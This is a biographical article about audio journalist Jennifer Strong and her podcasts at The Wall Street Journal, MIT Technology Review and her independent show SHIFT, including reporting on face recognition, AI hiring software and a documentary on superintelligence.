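# Jennifer Strong: from the Wall Street Journal to AI podcast journalism

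## Early radio work and The Future of Everything at The Wall Street Journal

Jennifer Strong is an American audio journalist who reports on technology, and since 2017 mainly on artificial intelligence. Her three main programmes are *The Future of Everything*, which she created and hosted for The Wall Street Journal; *In Machines We Trust*, for MIT Technology Review; and *SHIFT*, an independent podcast she launched in 2023. *SHIFT* is distributed by PRX (Public Radio Exchange), a US nonprofit that supplies programmes to public radio stations and podcast listeners.

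Strong works mostly in long-form audio reporting, which follows one subject at length. She relies on field recordings, made where a story happens, such as in a laboratory or a factory, instead of in a studio. Whoever controls a podcast's RSS feed, the file that delivers new episodes to subscribers, keeps the audience even after the host leaves or the name changes. The episodes Strong made for the Journal in 2017 and 2018, for example, are now in the back catalogue of *WSJ's Bold Names*, an interview show with business leaders that has other hosts.

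### Training in radio

Most public information about Strong's early career comes from her own account in an interview with Dave Reddy for Big Valley Marketing's *Jennifer Strong, Executive Editor and Host of SHIFT Podcast*. She started in radio at 12, in Tennessee, after hearing a community station repeatedly ask on air for people to work there. She made an appointment, and the manager laughed when a child turned up but let her stay. Announcers then needed a federal licence, and she got one. She read out notices about yard sales and lost dogs, took calls from people selling lawnmowers, and set up bluegrass musicians in the studio. The station took her off the obituaries because she kept stumbling over the names and apologising on air.

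Strong chose Gardner-Webb University, in a North Carolina town with a single stoplight, because the university offered her a scholarship and a 50,000-watt station in town offered her a job. She studied communications, along with politics and religion, and expected to become a war correspondent. Local television paid her about $20 for a report she had shot and edited herself.

Strong came to Washington for a master's degree in journalism at American University, which led her to WAMU, one of the country's largest public radio stations. There she trained as an audio engineer, worked on *The Diane Rehm Show*, a talk programme, and helped to put it on the web. Over several stints she also reported, hosted on Saturday mornings and rose to news editor. For part of that time she produced a weekend show on business and personal finance for NPR, the national public radio network. The World's contributor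 biography, *Jennifer Strong*, identifies this as the *Motley Fool Radio Show* and puts her time on air at WAMU at five years. Strong says public radio's strict ethics rules taught her "to be really careful". Her engineering training mattered as much later, when she had to build a show with no technical staff.

### Tech News Briefing

Around 2004 or 2005, Strong became a full-time radio anchor for Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, presenting regular news bulletins. She stayed until 2007. She told Reddy that in about 2005 or 2006 she created and anchored a technology briefing that was the Journal's first podcast. A later speaker biography, New York Encounter's *Jennifer Strong*, more carefully describes *Tech News Briefing* as "one of the very first newsroom podcast series" and Strong as its host.

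Strong saw at once that the early briefing gave subscribers old news. The staff made each 12-minute episode the night before, and it took so long to download that a subscriber might hear the Nasdaq's closing prices at noon the next day. By then the subscriber, who paid extra for the Journal's technology coverage, had already read the articles that the anchor was reading aloud. Strong suggested calling in the reporter who had written the story and asking what had happened, what to watch for next and what had not made it into print.

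Newspaper podcasts now commonly use that format, but Strong had to wait about ten years to use it. The briefing disappeared for a while, then returned. By her account, she got to make the conversational version only after she came back to the Journal in 2015.

### Freelance reporting and the ivory market

In between, Strong freelanced. Anchoring had meant waking at two in the morning, and she wanted to do longer, more serious work than bulletins allowed. She made documentaries, worked for the BBC and reported on national security for Public Radio International (PRI), a programme distributor. Many of the pieces ran on *America Abroad*, a documentary series on international affairs. According to The World, their subjects included the dispute between the Pentagon and the CIA over who should run drone strikes, European attitudes to iPhone encryption, and how the United States should answer cyberattacks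 by foreign governments. She later returned to some of these subjects at the Journal.

Her best-documented story from those years is an investigation of the American market in elephant ivory. It was part of an hour-long programme on how wildlife crime funds armed groups, which appeared on 5 July 2015 as The World's *Poaching and Terrorism* (2015). America Abroad Media's *Poaching and Terrorism* contains the text of her report. It opens in Times Square, where federal agents send confiscated tusks and trinkets up a conveyor belt into a crusher, amid a cloud of white dust.

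She then explains why the seizures had not closed the market. American law allowed a limited trade in antique ivory. Telling old ivory from new requires DNA testing or a form of carbon dating, both expensive and hard to get, so dealers could make newly poached ivory look old and sell it openly. Strong visited shops in San Francisco's Chinatown with Zak Smith, an attorney at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Smith told her that some staff openly admitted selling illegal ivory and would help buyers get documents to resell it in New York, where the law was stricter. His colleague Elly Pepper estimated that the illegal share of the ivory on sale there had recently doubled to about half.

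Those numbers came from an advocacy group, and Strong did not leave them to stand alone. She took the point to Bob Dreher, the associate director of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, who said his agency had reached the same conclusion: the legal market was giving cover to the illegal one. She also reported why new rules were slow to arrive. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware told her that gun owners, musicians and antique dealers had pushed back hard against a proposed federal regulation. The National Press Club recognised the investigation in 2016, according to a conference biography, SABEW's *Jennifer Strong* (2019). (SABEW is the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing, an American association of business journalists.)

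### Making The Future of Everything

One of Strong's former managers brought her back to the Journal, as a freelancer in 2015 and then on staff from about 2016. She helped launch *Minute Briefing*, a short bulletin, and rework *Tech News Briefing* and *What's News*. She told Reddy that at the peak she was publishing seven podcasts a day, going in and out of the studio to talk to one reporter after another. By 2017 she was ready to leave again because, although she liked the Journal, she didn't want to keep making that many daily podcasts about the latest news from Congress.

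Strong stayed at the Journal because of *The Future of Everything*, which it introduced in May 2017. She wanted to cover artificial intelligence and quantum computing, and set out to disprove radio people's belief that these subjects were certain to lose an audience ("radio death", in her phrase). In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Podcasts With Jennifer Strong*, she says that she started covering AI in 2017 and is "in no way a technologist". She also wrote an article for the Journal arguing that AI would have to become boring before business leaders embraced it more.

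At the launch, Strong worked on the show alone, apart from a boss who edited her work. She recorded the interviews, chose the music, mixed it with the voices and inserted the advertisements.

The Journal's ban on tape syncs shaped the show's sound. In a tape sync, a common radio technique, the reporter asks questions by phone while a second person records the interviewee on site, and a producer later joins the two recordings so that both voices sound close. As Strong remembers the reasoning, a reporter who had not been there to record the sound could not know that it was authentic. The ban was a burden for a one-person show, since Strong had to travel to distant laboratories herself instead of sending someone with a microphone. The paper later relaxed the rule.

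Strong wanted to record on location. The Journal's studios dated from its AM radio days, and she thought they sounded poor through modern earphones. Many of the technologies she covered also did not exist yet as products, but listeners could hear the laboratories where people were trying to build them. So she taped on fishing boats and factory floors, and she recorded the compressor of a quantum computer that engineers were still trying to build.

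Strong flew over a mountain range to work out the idea of quantum annealing, which gave her an image to describe to listeners. Annealing is a way of solving problems that have an enormous number of possible answers, such as finding the cheapest routes for a delivery fleet. Each answer is like a point in a mountain landscape where height represents cost, so the best answer is at the bottom of the deepest valley. An ordinary search that only moves downhill may get stuck in a shallow valley, but a quantum annealer can, in effect, pass through a ridge to a lower valley on the other side. Strong's insistence on going to look later grew into a refusal to believe that a technology works until somebody shows her.

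### What the show covered

The second season of *WSJ's The Future of Everything* began on 25 October 2017. Two consecutive episodes in February 2018 covered quantum computing, and "Artificial Intelligence - With Very Real Biases" followed on 27 February. Bias in AI systems later became one of Strong's main subjects at MIT Technology Review. An episode on 25 April covered people's changing relationship with AI assistants. Strong and her colleagues also covered bitcoin, deadly storms, human fertility, transplant organs and gene-edited food.

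Besides field reporting, the podcast carried recordings of stage talks, which take far less work than a trip to a laboratory. Between 9 and 17 May 2018, the Journal released ten talks from its Future of Everything Festival, including one by the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov on how AI could make people free.

In an interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Strong described an episode she taped at Duke University on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. She considered it rather nerdy, but once a year it shot up the podcast charts, and nobody on the show could work out why. It turned out that a nursing course, probably in continuing education, was assigning it to students years after its release.

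Strong is the only source for the size of the audience. She told Reddy that the show had "tens of millions of downloads" and was briefly in the top five of the charts. The staff had grown by the third season, for which The Webby Awards' *The Future of Everything (Season 3)* (2019) credits nine people, including five producers, a technical director and John Wordock as executive producer. Strong's description of making everything alone fits the launch, but by the third season she was hosting with a team.

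### The Next Battlefield

Her work from this period that deals most directly with AI is *The Next Battlefield*, a miniseries on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and how both are changing war. She worked on it with two Journal writers, Robert McMillan and Steven Rosenbush, and five people who also worked on the third season.

SABEW's *2018 Best in Business contest winners and honorees* lists it as an honorable mention for audio, behind a podcast from the Indianapolis Business Journal. Military Reporters & Editors, an association of journalists who cover the armed forces, gave Strong its online award (*2019 MRE Journalism Contest winners announced*, 2019). MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Jennifer Strong*, identifies the winning entry as the miniseries. The judges mentioned a cyberattack on a suburban water plant and a battlefield simulation, and wrote that she "expertly blends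 sound and dialogue to create a narrative with complex images". A cyberattack is hard to portray on the radio because it makes no sound. The jury's praise also carries some weight because its members know the military beat and would have quickly noticed if a technology reporter were out of her depth.

### The 2019 Webby and other honours

Strong's biographies disagree about whether *The Future of Everything* won the best-known prize, the 2019 Webby for technology podcasts. The Webbys are annual awards for internet work. MIT Technology Review calls the podcast the winner, but SABEW calls it a nominee in the biography for its May 2019 conference.

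The Webby Awards list the third season of *The Future of Everything* as a "Webby Winner" for 2019. The conference biography differs probably because somebody wrote it before the winners were announced and never updated it. The organisers had announced them by 23 April, the date of The Webby Awards' *Webby Podcast April 23, 2019* (2019). RAIN News reported that every podcast category had two winners that year, one for "Best" and one by public vote. The other winner in technology was *The Vergecast*, from the technology site The Verge. Judging by the label on its entry, the Journal's podcast appears to have won the "Best" prize.

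Strong's biographies are the only sources for her other honours. SABEW's lists a 2018 Excellence in Financial Journalism Award for audio at a large media institution, and MIT Technology Review's adds a New York Press Club award for best podcast and a finalist place at the iHeartRadio Podcast Awards. SABEW also made her a Goldschmidt Fellow in data journalism in 2019.

### Leaving the Journal

Strong had already left by the time of that conference, on 17 May 2019. The reasons she gave Reddy concerned freedom more than any quarrel. At the start she had been one person with no budget in a newsroom of about a thousand, and she could do as she pleased because nobody was watching. Once the show did well, "all eyes" were on it and, by her account, her superiors began to want something more conventional. She had seen NPR turn down ideas that other companies made into hits, and she wanted to work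 where she could still try things and break them.

Strong hosted the first three seasons of *WSJ's The Future of Everything*. She then left the Journal for MIT Technology Review, partly to learn from the editor who ran it, and found a much smaller newsroom with no means of publishing audio. The Journal was still publishing the podcast in 2024, with Alex Ossola among its journalists and episodes on subjects such as digital copies of human organs.

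## In Machines We Trust at MIT Technology Review

Strong wanted to learn from Gideon Lichfield, then editor in chief of MIT Technology Review. None of her biographies dates her appointment there, but she had left the Journal by May 2019, and the magazine was advertising her new podcast by 11 July 2020. *Our mission*, a staff page from Lichfield's time at the magazine, lists her as senior editor for podcasts and live journalism. A later speaker biography lists her as editorial director of audio and live journalism, and she held a director's post until summer 2023.

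Strong told Big Valley Marketing that the newsroom had about 20 people when she joined and perhaps 12 when she left, and that she was the only full-time employee working on audio. As she remembers it, the magazine had never made anything in audio. That may be an overstatement, since the magazine had a second podcast, *Deep Tech*, and her team was directing listeners to it by October 2020.

In a farewell note on the podcast's page, the team named Strong and Emma Cillekens as the creators of MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust*. Cillekens was also a producer throughout, and Anthony Green joined as a producer during the first season. Tate Ryan-Mosley and Karen Hao, the magazine's senior AI reporter, reported and produced many of the early episodes. Lichfield and Michael Reilly, the executive editor, edited them, and Mat Honan edited most of the later ones. Jacob Gorski was technical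 director at the launch and wrote the music. Garret Lang mixed the later seasons and composed music for them.

The show was about "the automation of everything". Strong told the podcast MetaPod that episodes started with the team wondering how shops or personnel departments were using AI, and that the answers often surprised them. Most episodes ran about 20 minutes. The show came out roughly every two weeks until September 2022, and weekly after that.

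### Face recognition

The magazine released the first four episodes together on 12 August 2020. All four were about face recognition, software that identifies a person by comparing an image of a face with stored images.

The opening episode tells the story of Robert Williams, a Black man Detroit police arrested for a theft he had nothing to do with, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to an image of the thief. Listeners hear from Williams and his wife, Melissa. According to MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust* series page, it was less unusual that police had used face recognition than that "they told him about it". If police don't tell suspects that software identified them, nobody can trace a wrongful arrest to a bad match. Williams later sued. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, and its police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition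 match alone.

For the second episode, Strong's team interviewed Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces. Its database was among the largest in the world, and Strong found that she was in it. Ton-That told the team that face recognition would become widespread whether or not governments regulated it.

Strong went to Las Vegas for the third. The city's police had one of the stricter American policies on when officers may use the software, despite the city's reputation for watching everybody. Captain Dori Koren of the Las Vegas police and Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief in Miami, spoke for departments that used it. Other guests included Phil Mayor of the American Civil Liberties Union in Michigan and Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group. American departments differed widely and had little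 agreement on good practice, so people's protection depended largely on where they were recorded.

The fourth episode was about regulation. At the time, activists feared that police would use the software to arrest people protesting the killing of George Floyd. The guests included Deborah Raji, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, and Artem Kuharenko of NTechLab, a Russian developer. Strong later told MIT Sloan Management Review that in 2020 researchers she knew had been sure the software would fail on people wearing masks, but that it was working on them within about 90 days. She said one Russian group, which she didn't name, could also check how well a mask fitted, see who the wearer was with and read the wearer's number plate.

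Strong and her colleagues made four more episodes between 18 November and 19 December 2020, and these moved away from police investigations:

- Christopher Howell, a data scientist and protester, was turning the technology on police officers who did not identify themselves.
- Housing projects, homeless shelters and schools were using it to control who came in, usually with little publicity. Some of the people interviewed saw a way to get services to vulnerable people, and others an invasion of privacy.
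- Sports venues were using face mapping and related tracking on spectators and players. The guests included an analyst from the Minnesota Vikings football team.
- Shops were using cameras to recognise customers and to estimate their age and mood. They rarely asked permission and mostly did not have to.

The later episodes, about shops, are arguably more useful than those about suspects because they apply to nearly every listener. Strong kept reporting that the software worked badly on women and people with dark skin, until a visit to Rwanda in 2023 made that conclusion less clear-cut.

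### Stories from the newsroom

The staff was small, so many episodes drew on the magazine's written journalism. MIT Technology Review credits Hao with the reporting for a December 2020 interview with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had forced out two weeks earlier. Hao had also drawn a flowchart to help readers decide whether something counts as AI, and Strong and Cillekens turned it into a short radio play, with colleagues from the art department doing some of the voices. In January 2023 Strong hosted an episode on Eileen Guo's investigation of robot vacuum cleaners, one of which had taken photos of a woman on the toilet that ended up on Facebook.

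### The hiring series

The second large investigation ran in four parts from 23 June to 4 August 2021. It covered automated hiring, the use of software to match, screen, test or interview job applicants. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, reported it. Strong, Cillekens, Green and Hao produced it, and Reilly edited it. Schellmann also wrote four accompanying articles with Sheridan Wall, according to NYU's *In Machines We Trust*.

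The first part was about software that matches people to job vacancies. The heads of the job sites ZipRecruiter and CareerBuilder explained their side, as did John Jersin, a former LinkedIn vice president. Such software can favour people by sex or race, and in at least one case an applicant's chances depended on having played lacrosse in high school.

The series then covered interviews, followed by the computer games that some employers use as tests. For the episode on games, the reporters tried some of the tests and asked whom they might disadvantage. They spoke to Frida Polli, whose company Pymetrics makes such games; Henry Claypool, a disability policy expert; and Keith Sonderling, a member of the federal commission that enforces laws against job discrimination. In the last episode, Jamaal Eggleston, who works at a Brooklyn charity preparing people for jobs, and several businesses described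 how applicants could write a résumé that the software would pass.

Seven people speak in the interview episode, but the team's notes list 19 people it talked to, as well as students and teachers from the Brooklyn charity.

### Testing interview software in German

That episode contained the programme's best-known finding. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* describes how the reporters posted a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on two systems, MyInterview and Curious Thing, and told each one which traits they wanted, such as attention to detail or humility. Schellmann then applied for the job.

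Curious Thing interviewed her by phone. She answered normally the first time and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then retook the interview, answering every question by reading aloud in German from the Wikipedia article on psychometrics. The software gave her 6 out of 9 for English, and gave her the same score when she repeated the German interview.

MyInterview used video answers to assess candidates' personalities and estimate how well they fitted the job, rather than to score their English. Schellmann read out the same German article, and the system rated her a 73% match, in the top half of everyone the reporters had asked to apply. It also transcribed her German as if it were English. The transcript began: "So humidity is desk a beat-up. Sociology, does it iron?"

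Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said its algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice, not her words. Fred Oswald, who studies hiring at Rice University, replied that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality and that employers shouldn't use it. Han Xu, Curious Thing's chief technology officer, wrote that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result an "extremely valuable data point", but he didn't explain how the system had produced it.

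Two tests by one German speaker can't establish an error rate, and real applicants for English-speaking jobs don't recite Wikipedia in German. The lower score also suggests that the software detected something. But an employer would probably read 6 out of 9 as usable English, and Schellmann had not spoken any. This shows that the score did not reliably measure what it was labeled as measuring. The MyInterview result is also damaging, because candidates can hardly prepare for an interview in which their answers don't matter. Schellmann and Wall allowed that such systems might reduce bias, and were careful not to claim that people do the job better. They complained mainly that few systems had been independently tested and that their makers would not explain how they worked.

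Strong told the story differently in her 2024 interview with Big Valley Marketing. She said the reporters first wondered whether the software was advanced enough to translate. A laboratory assistant then tried Chinese and got "pretty great scores". After the reporters had consulted several academics, the company's chief executive laughed and explained that the product was checking "vocal confidence", meaning how sure applicants sounded of their English. Strong took this to mean that hiring was back where it started, because software that was supposed to stop the most confident man in the room from getting the job was rewarding confidence.

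The published article includes neither a Chinese speaker nor a laughing chief executive. The only similar explanation in it came from MyInterview's psychologist and concerned personality, not English. Strong may have mixed up the two companies after three years, or she may have remembered material that the reporters left out (MyInterview's chief executive does appear in the episode). The article is the better source for what happened, and it does not support her point about confidence, at least as an explanation of the English score.

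Other people also retold the test loosely. *Inhuman Resources*, an article on fears about AI hiring, wrongly says both systems gave high marks for English, while Gizmodo correctly reported that both gave good marks to someone who answered in German. MIT's careers office recommended all four episodes to job-seekers (MIT, 2023). Schellmann later wrote *The Algorithm*, a book about AI in hiring and the workplace. A biographical note to NPR's *AI is screening your resume* (2025) describes *In Machines We Trust* as a four-part podcast that Schellmann created. Schellmann reported the four hiring episodes, but the show was already ten months old when they began.

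### Oral histories and live interviews

In October 2021 Strong, Green and Cillekens began *I Was There When*, a series of oral histories within the podcast. The first, released on 13 October, featured Joseph Atick, who helped build the first commercially viable face recognition system and had already spoken in the episode about shops. Garry Kasparov talked about chess computers, Marc Raibert of Boston Dynamics about teaching robots to run, and Dave Johnson of Moderna about AI's part in making a vaccine. Most of the recordings last 10 to 16 minutes.

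Most of the speakers were founders or executives, and people who built a technology tend to remember it favorably. One exception was Sophie Zhang, a former data scientist at Facebook. She became consumed there by finding and removing fake accounts that people were using to sway elections, and the company fired her.

The programme also carried conversations from the magazine's conferences, which were part of Strong's job. The best known is with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks often called the "Godfather of AI". Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, interviewed him on stage at the MIT Media Lab in 2023. Strong and Cillekens produced the episode. Such recordings became common in the programme's last year, and one listener complained on Apple Podcasts that a show about new technologies had "slowly devolved into people talking back and forth".

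### In an experimental plane

Two episodes of In Machines We Trust covered air combat. The first, on 22 February 2023, was about AI that flies aircraft. Late in 2022 the US Department of Defense had run a dozen test flights in which AI agents piloted an experimental fighter jet. The second, on 8 March, was about using AI to train human pilots, and Strong took a flight herself for that episode.

Strong flew over the Pacific with a former Top Gun pilot from Red 6, a company that uses augmented reality to let pilots fight artificial aircraft while flying real planes. Explaining the purpose to MIT Sloan Management Review, she said that pilots go almost directly from a simulator to a real aircraft, and that a great many have died in training accidents. They also rarely get to practise against a Chinese jet, she said, so they practise against each other, with one pretending to fly a different plane.

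Strong doubted the display more than the idea of training pilots against computer-generated aircraft. She could hardly read her phone on a sunny pavement, and her virtual reality headsets stopped working if she left the living room, so she wanted to know whether a pilot could see a computer-generated fighter at sunset, at speed and under heavy acceleration. A single flight as a passenger was a fair test of that, but it could not answer the much harder question of whether pilots who train this way fight better or crash less.

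### The Extortion Economy and Curious Coincidence

Strong had a smaller role in the magazine's two limited series. *The Extortion Economy*, made with the investigative newsroom ProPublica, is about ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. Meg Marco of ProPublica hosted the five episodes, which drew on reporting by her colleagues Renee Dudley and Daniel Golden. Cillekens, Ryan-Mosley and Green produced them, with Marco and Strong as executive producers. The opening episode compares ransomware with older kinds of extortion through a piracy expert, a school administrator and a kidnapping victim.

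*Curious Coincidence*, also in five parts, followed in February 2022. In it, Antonio Regalado, the magazine's biomedicine editor, examined the origins of covid-19, including the virus's genome and the possibility of a laboratory accident, and presented the question as an unsolved detective story. The Webby Awards' *Curious Coincidence* credits Strong as the series' creator and editor and Golda Arthur as its executive producer, and lists it as a nominee among health, science and education series.

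### Awards and reviews

The Newswomen's Club of New York confirms two awards for *In Machines We Trust*. It gave Strong and Cillekens its award for investigative audio for their work on face recognition in policing (Newswomen's Club of New York's *The 2020 Front Page Awards*). A year later it gave the same award to Strong, Schellmann, Cillekens and Hao (Newswomen's Club of New York's *2021 Front Page Award Winners*). Schellmann's inclusion suggests that the second award was for the hiring series.

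The show did not win a Webby in 2021, although a biography on Ragan Training's site calls Strong "a 2021 Webby winner". Podcast Business Journal's *Who Won a Webby This Year?* (2021) lists *Equity* and *Get Wired* as the technology winners and does not include *In Machines We Trust* in any category. MetaPod's biography calls the show a finalist, which is probably right.

The Ambies' *2021 Winners & Nominees* also lists the podcast as a nominee for best knowledge, science or tech podcast, which NPR's *Short Wave* won. It lost the technology prize at the Publisher Podcast Awards to *Engineering Matters*. New York Festivals' *Winners Gallery* lists the hiring series as a finalist. The fighter-plane recording was a finalist for podcast of the year at the Drum Awards in London, but only Strong's biographies, such as the Pulitzer Center's, mention that. The team counted 19 nominations in three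 years in its farewell note. Strong says the podcast had millions of downloads, but she is the only source for that figure.

In June 2023, The New York Times included the show in Emma Dibdin's unranked list of six podcasts to help listeners understand the AI boom. New York Encounter's biography says the newspaper named it one of 2023's best on AI, though the list also included a five-year-old drama. In the full text, which Oman Observer's *6 podcasts to make sense of AI* (2023) reprinted, Dibdin calls the programme "deeply researched" and suggests starting with "When AI hears a problem", Schellmann's episode on software that looks for signs of illness in people's voices. Strong says the Times piece, another Ambie nomination and a sixth Webby nomination all came at about the time she and her team lost their jobs.

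## SHIFT and The Race to Superintelligence

MIT Technology Review released the last episode of *In Machines We Trust* on 14 August 2023, three years and two days after the first. In the 27-minute episode, "That's a wrap!", the team played highlights and invited listeners to follow them to a new show, *SHIFT*. In their note for MIT Technology Review, they thanked their colleagues by name but did not mention that they had lost their jobs. Strong spoke about the job losses in the interview that Big Valley Marketing released on 20 August 2024.

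Many audio journalists lost work that year. In March, NPR moved to cut 10% of its staff to close a budget gap of more than $30 million, according to Michigan Public's *NPR cancels 4 podcasts amid major layoffs* (2023). It ended podcasts including *Invisibilia* and *Rough Translation*, which critics had praised. Strong told Reddy that the advertising market had collapsed. That probably hurt the magazine's podcast too, though the team gave no reason for the closure in its farewell.

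The magazine kept the RSS feed of Strong's old show, so she had to find her listeners again. It now uses the feed for *MIT Technology Review Narrated*, in which voice actors read one of its articles each week. The feed still includes the old episodes, along with the introductions to *The Extortion Economy* and *Curious Coincidence*. By August 2024, Strong told Big Valley Marketing, *SHIFT* had grown to about half the size of the old show, though she gave no download figures.

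### A year without pay

Before the closure, *In Machines We Trust* had an offer of public radio distribution. The magazine never used it, so Strong took the deal herself. Her distributor, PRX, had a weekly audience of 6.8 million on air and online in 2023, according to PRX's *Choose your own Adventure* (2023). That figure covers all PRX programmes, and a new podcast reaches only a small fraction of that audience.

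PRX hosts the audio files and can insert advertisements into them, but the deal evidently did not cover the cost of making the show. Strong says she and her old colleagues "made the show for free for an entire year". They chose a simpler format than before, partly because there was so little advertising. She also had no money for marketing.

Most of the names in the credits are familiar. Emma Cillekens and Anthony Green helped produce the first season, Garret Lang mixed it, and Lang and Jacob Gorski wrote the music. Green also made the artwork until Meg Marco, the host of *The Extortion Economy*, took over in November 2024. Since then the credits have usually listed Strong "with help from Emma Cillekens", which is close to how Strong worked when she launched *The Future of Everything*.

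### Interviews, stages and oral histories

*SHIFT* is a weekly show about how automation affects daily life. A typical episode lasts 18 minutes and has one guest. Strong had released 146 episodes by June 2026, including many repeats. For example, she has run a 2024 conversation with the space entrepreneur Kam Ghaffarian and an interview with Dor Skuler, who makes a companion robot for older people, three times each.

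In some episodes, Strong talks with other reporters about their work. In June 2024 she spoke to Khari Johnson of CalMatters, a California news site, about teachers who use AI to grade essays, and asked who was checking the software. A week earlier her guest was Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. His team built Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their images to damage any AI model trained on them.

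The oral histories continue *I Was There When*, the series Strong began at the magazine. The speakers include Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind much of the progress in computer vision, and Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum computing laboratory. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the European Union's AI Act, explained in November 2024 that he had quit his job over worries about putting the law into practice. Strong told Reddy that she hoped to put the recordings in a museum.

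Strong uses the term "oral history" loosely, however. Several of these episodes are interviews with executives about products they are selling now. Of the 13 episodes she released between 26 February and 21 May 2025, 11 feature a founder or chief executive, who was the only guest in nine of them. This is partly because interviewing one willing executive costs far less than an investigation like the hiring series. As a result, listeners often hear a company's claims with only Strong there to question them.

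Strong records many other episodes on stage at conferences such as Web Summit, a large technology fair. She also still reports from the field. In 2025 she toured a laboratory at Recursion, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines, and in 2026 she toured a factory that makes salmon fillets without fish. For an earlier episode she got into the back of a police car in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, to find out how officers use AI.

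In Rwanda in 2023, Strong also met women who were building face recognition systems for a Black population. She told Reddy that these systems "absolutely worked", contrary to what she had reported for four years. She gave no error rates, so how well they worked is unclear. Still, her account fits a common explanation for the earlier failures, that the software does badly on the kinds of faces its developers left out of the training data.

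### Three episodes from 2025 and 2026

*SHIFT* can cover news quickly, which *In Machines We Trust* seldom did. On 29 January 2025, as Silicon Valley was beginning to take notice of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, Strong released an episode on the company. Her guest was Daniela Hernandez, a technology editor and neuroscientist who had worked on *The Race to Superintelligence*. They discussed which beliefs about AI development DeepSeek's rise had called into question.

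On 25 March 2026, in "What Does It Mean if AI Agents Turn Marxist?", Strong interviewed Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Developers now let them store what they learn on one job and use it on the next, and Strong asked what happens if that experience changes their work in ways nobody predicted. She presented this as a new form of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want.

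She had covered the older form a year before with Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. In that version, people give a machine instructions or examples that don't quite express what they mean, and the machine follows them anyway. Hall's version is harder to test for, because a company could give an agent good instructions, check its behaviour before using it, and still find months later that it had developed new habits while working.

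Strong returned to the subject of her best-known investigation in "Hired by an Algorithm", from 21 January 2026. She interviewed Hilke Schellmann, who had reported the hiring series, before an audience at a Manhattan bookshop. All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that promotes responsible technology, helped organise the recording. Strong and Schellmann discussed whether software removes human bias from hiring or adds bias of its own.

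The show was still coming out in June 2026. On 10 June Strong reran the 2025 episode *Meet the CIA's Former Digital Chief*, an oral history with Jennifer Ewbank, who had led the agency's work on AI as its deputy director for digital innovation.

### The Race to Superintelligence

Strong's most ambitious work since leaving the magazine is a one-hour radio documentary, which she told Reddy was closer to what she had made for *In Machines We Trust*. She paid for it with a grant from the AI Accountability Network, a Pulitzer Center programme for journalists who report on AI. The center, a nonprofit with no connection to the Pulitzer Prizes, funds more than 170 reporting projects a year.

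Strong made the documentary for public radio first. It was a PRX programme, though her biographies describe it as a documentary "for NPR stations", which can imply that NPR produced it. Local news directors decided whether to broadcast it, so when Reddy invited her to advertise it, she could only suggest that listeners ask their own station.

The podcast version came out on *SHIFT* in three parts, on 9, 16 and 23 October 2024. The parts last about 18, 19 and 22 minutes, about as long in total as the radio programme. Strong created and produced *The Race to Superintelligence* (2024) with Cillekens, Hernandez and Marco. Sonya Gurwitt, Niamh McAuliffe, Green and Luke Robert Mason helped with research and production. Lang mixed the programme and wrote the music with Gorski.

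The first part is a history of AI up to the present. The only guest named in the credits is Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times who had written *Genius Makers*, a book about the researchers who developed neural networks and the companies that competed to hire them.

In her summary for the Pulitzer Center, Strong describes superintelligence as a future AI "capable of doing anything the human brain can do". Most researchers would call that artificial general intelligence and keep "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at nearly everything. The distinction matters because the summary also mentions executives' predictions, which in 2024 ranged from a few years to a few decades. AI could far surpass people soon after matching them if it then speeds up its own development, or much later if it doesn't. A listener who uses one word for both stages can't ask which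 timing an executive expects.

The second part covers what the summary calls "perceived and real threats". These range from existential fears (that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it) to the loss of trust, privacy and consent. Strong had already reported on privacy and consent for years.

The phrase leaves it unclear which threats Strong considers merely perceived. The order suggests the existential ones. If so, many experts would disagree, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose stage interview had run on *In Machines We Trust*. It makes sense to cover both kinds of threat in one programme, since both can grow when companies rush to release products before their competitors. But the evidence for them differs. A reporter can find someone the police arrested because of a bad match, while the case for existential risk depends on arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

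Although the documentary is about superintelligence, its last third covers the ethical problems and opportunities of AI systems people already use. This suited Strong's purpose. She told Reddy that many people feel they don't know enough to take part in decisions about AI, and she wanted to give everybody "permission to ask what is AI", what is new about it and what they have seen before.

Strong repeated the three parts on 28 May, 25 June and 23 July 2025. Their running times had not changed, so she had apparently not updated them. The history in the first part would therefore have stopped before DeepSeek's rise. In 2024 she had planned further hours on hiring and probably on face recognition. She returned to hiring in the bookshop interview with Schellmann, but as a conversation rather than a documentary.

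### The Next Innovation and paid work

Strong also hosts *The Next Innovation*, a podcast she did not create. Its sponsor is Enterprise Ireland, the government agency that helps Irish companies grow and export. Its producer is Situation Room Studios, the podcast and live events division of Global Situation Room, a communications consultancy.

Situation Room Studios announced her as the new host in *Award-Winning Host Jennifer Strong Joins "The Next Innovation" Podcast*, an undated press release probably from late 2025. The first season had more than 120,000 downloads, according to the studio. The studio promised that her season would cover sports technology, farming and cybersecurity, with a focus on "groundbreaking Irish companies". *The Next Innovation* therefore partly promotes the kind of business its sponsor exists to support.

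In 2024 Strong told Reddy that she records many live events for *SHIFT*, but only if the event is journalism. She would not take money to emcee for somebody "and then go put them on the air", because "that's not how journalism works".

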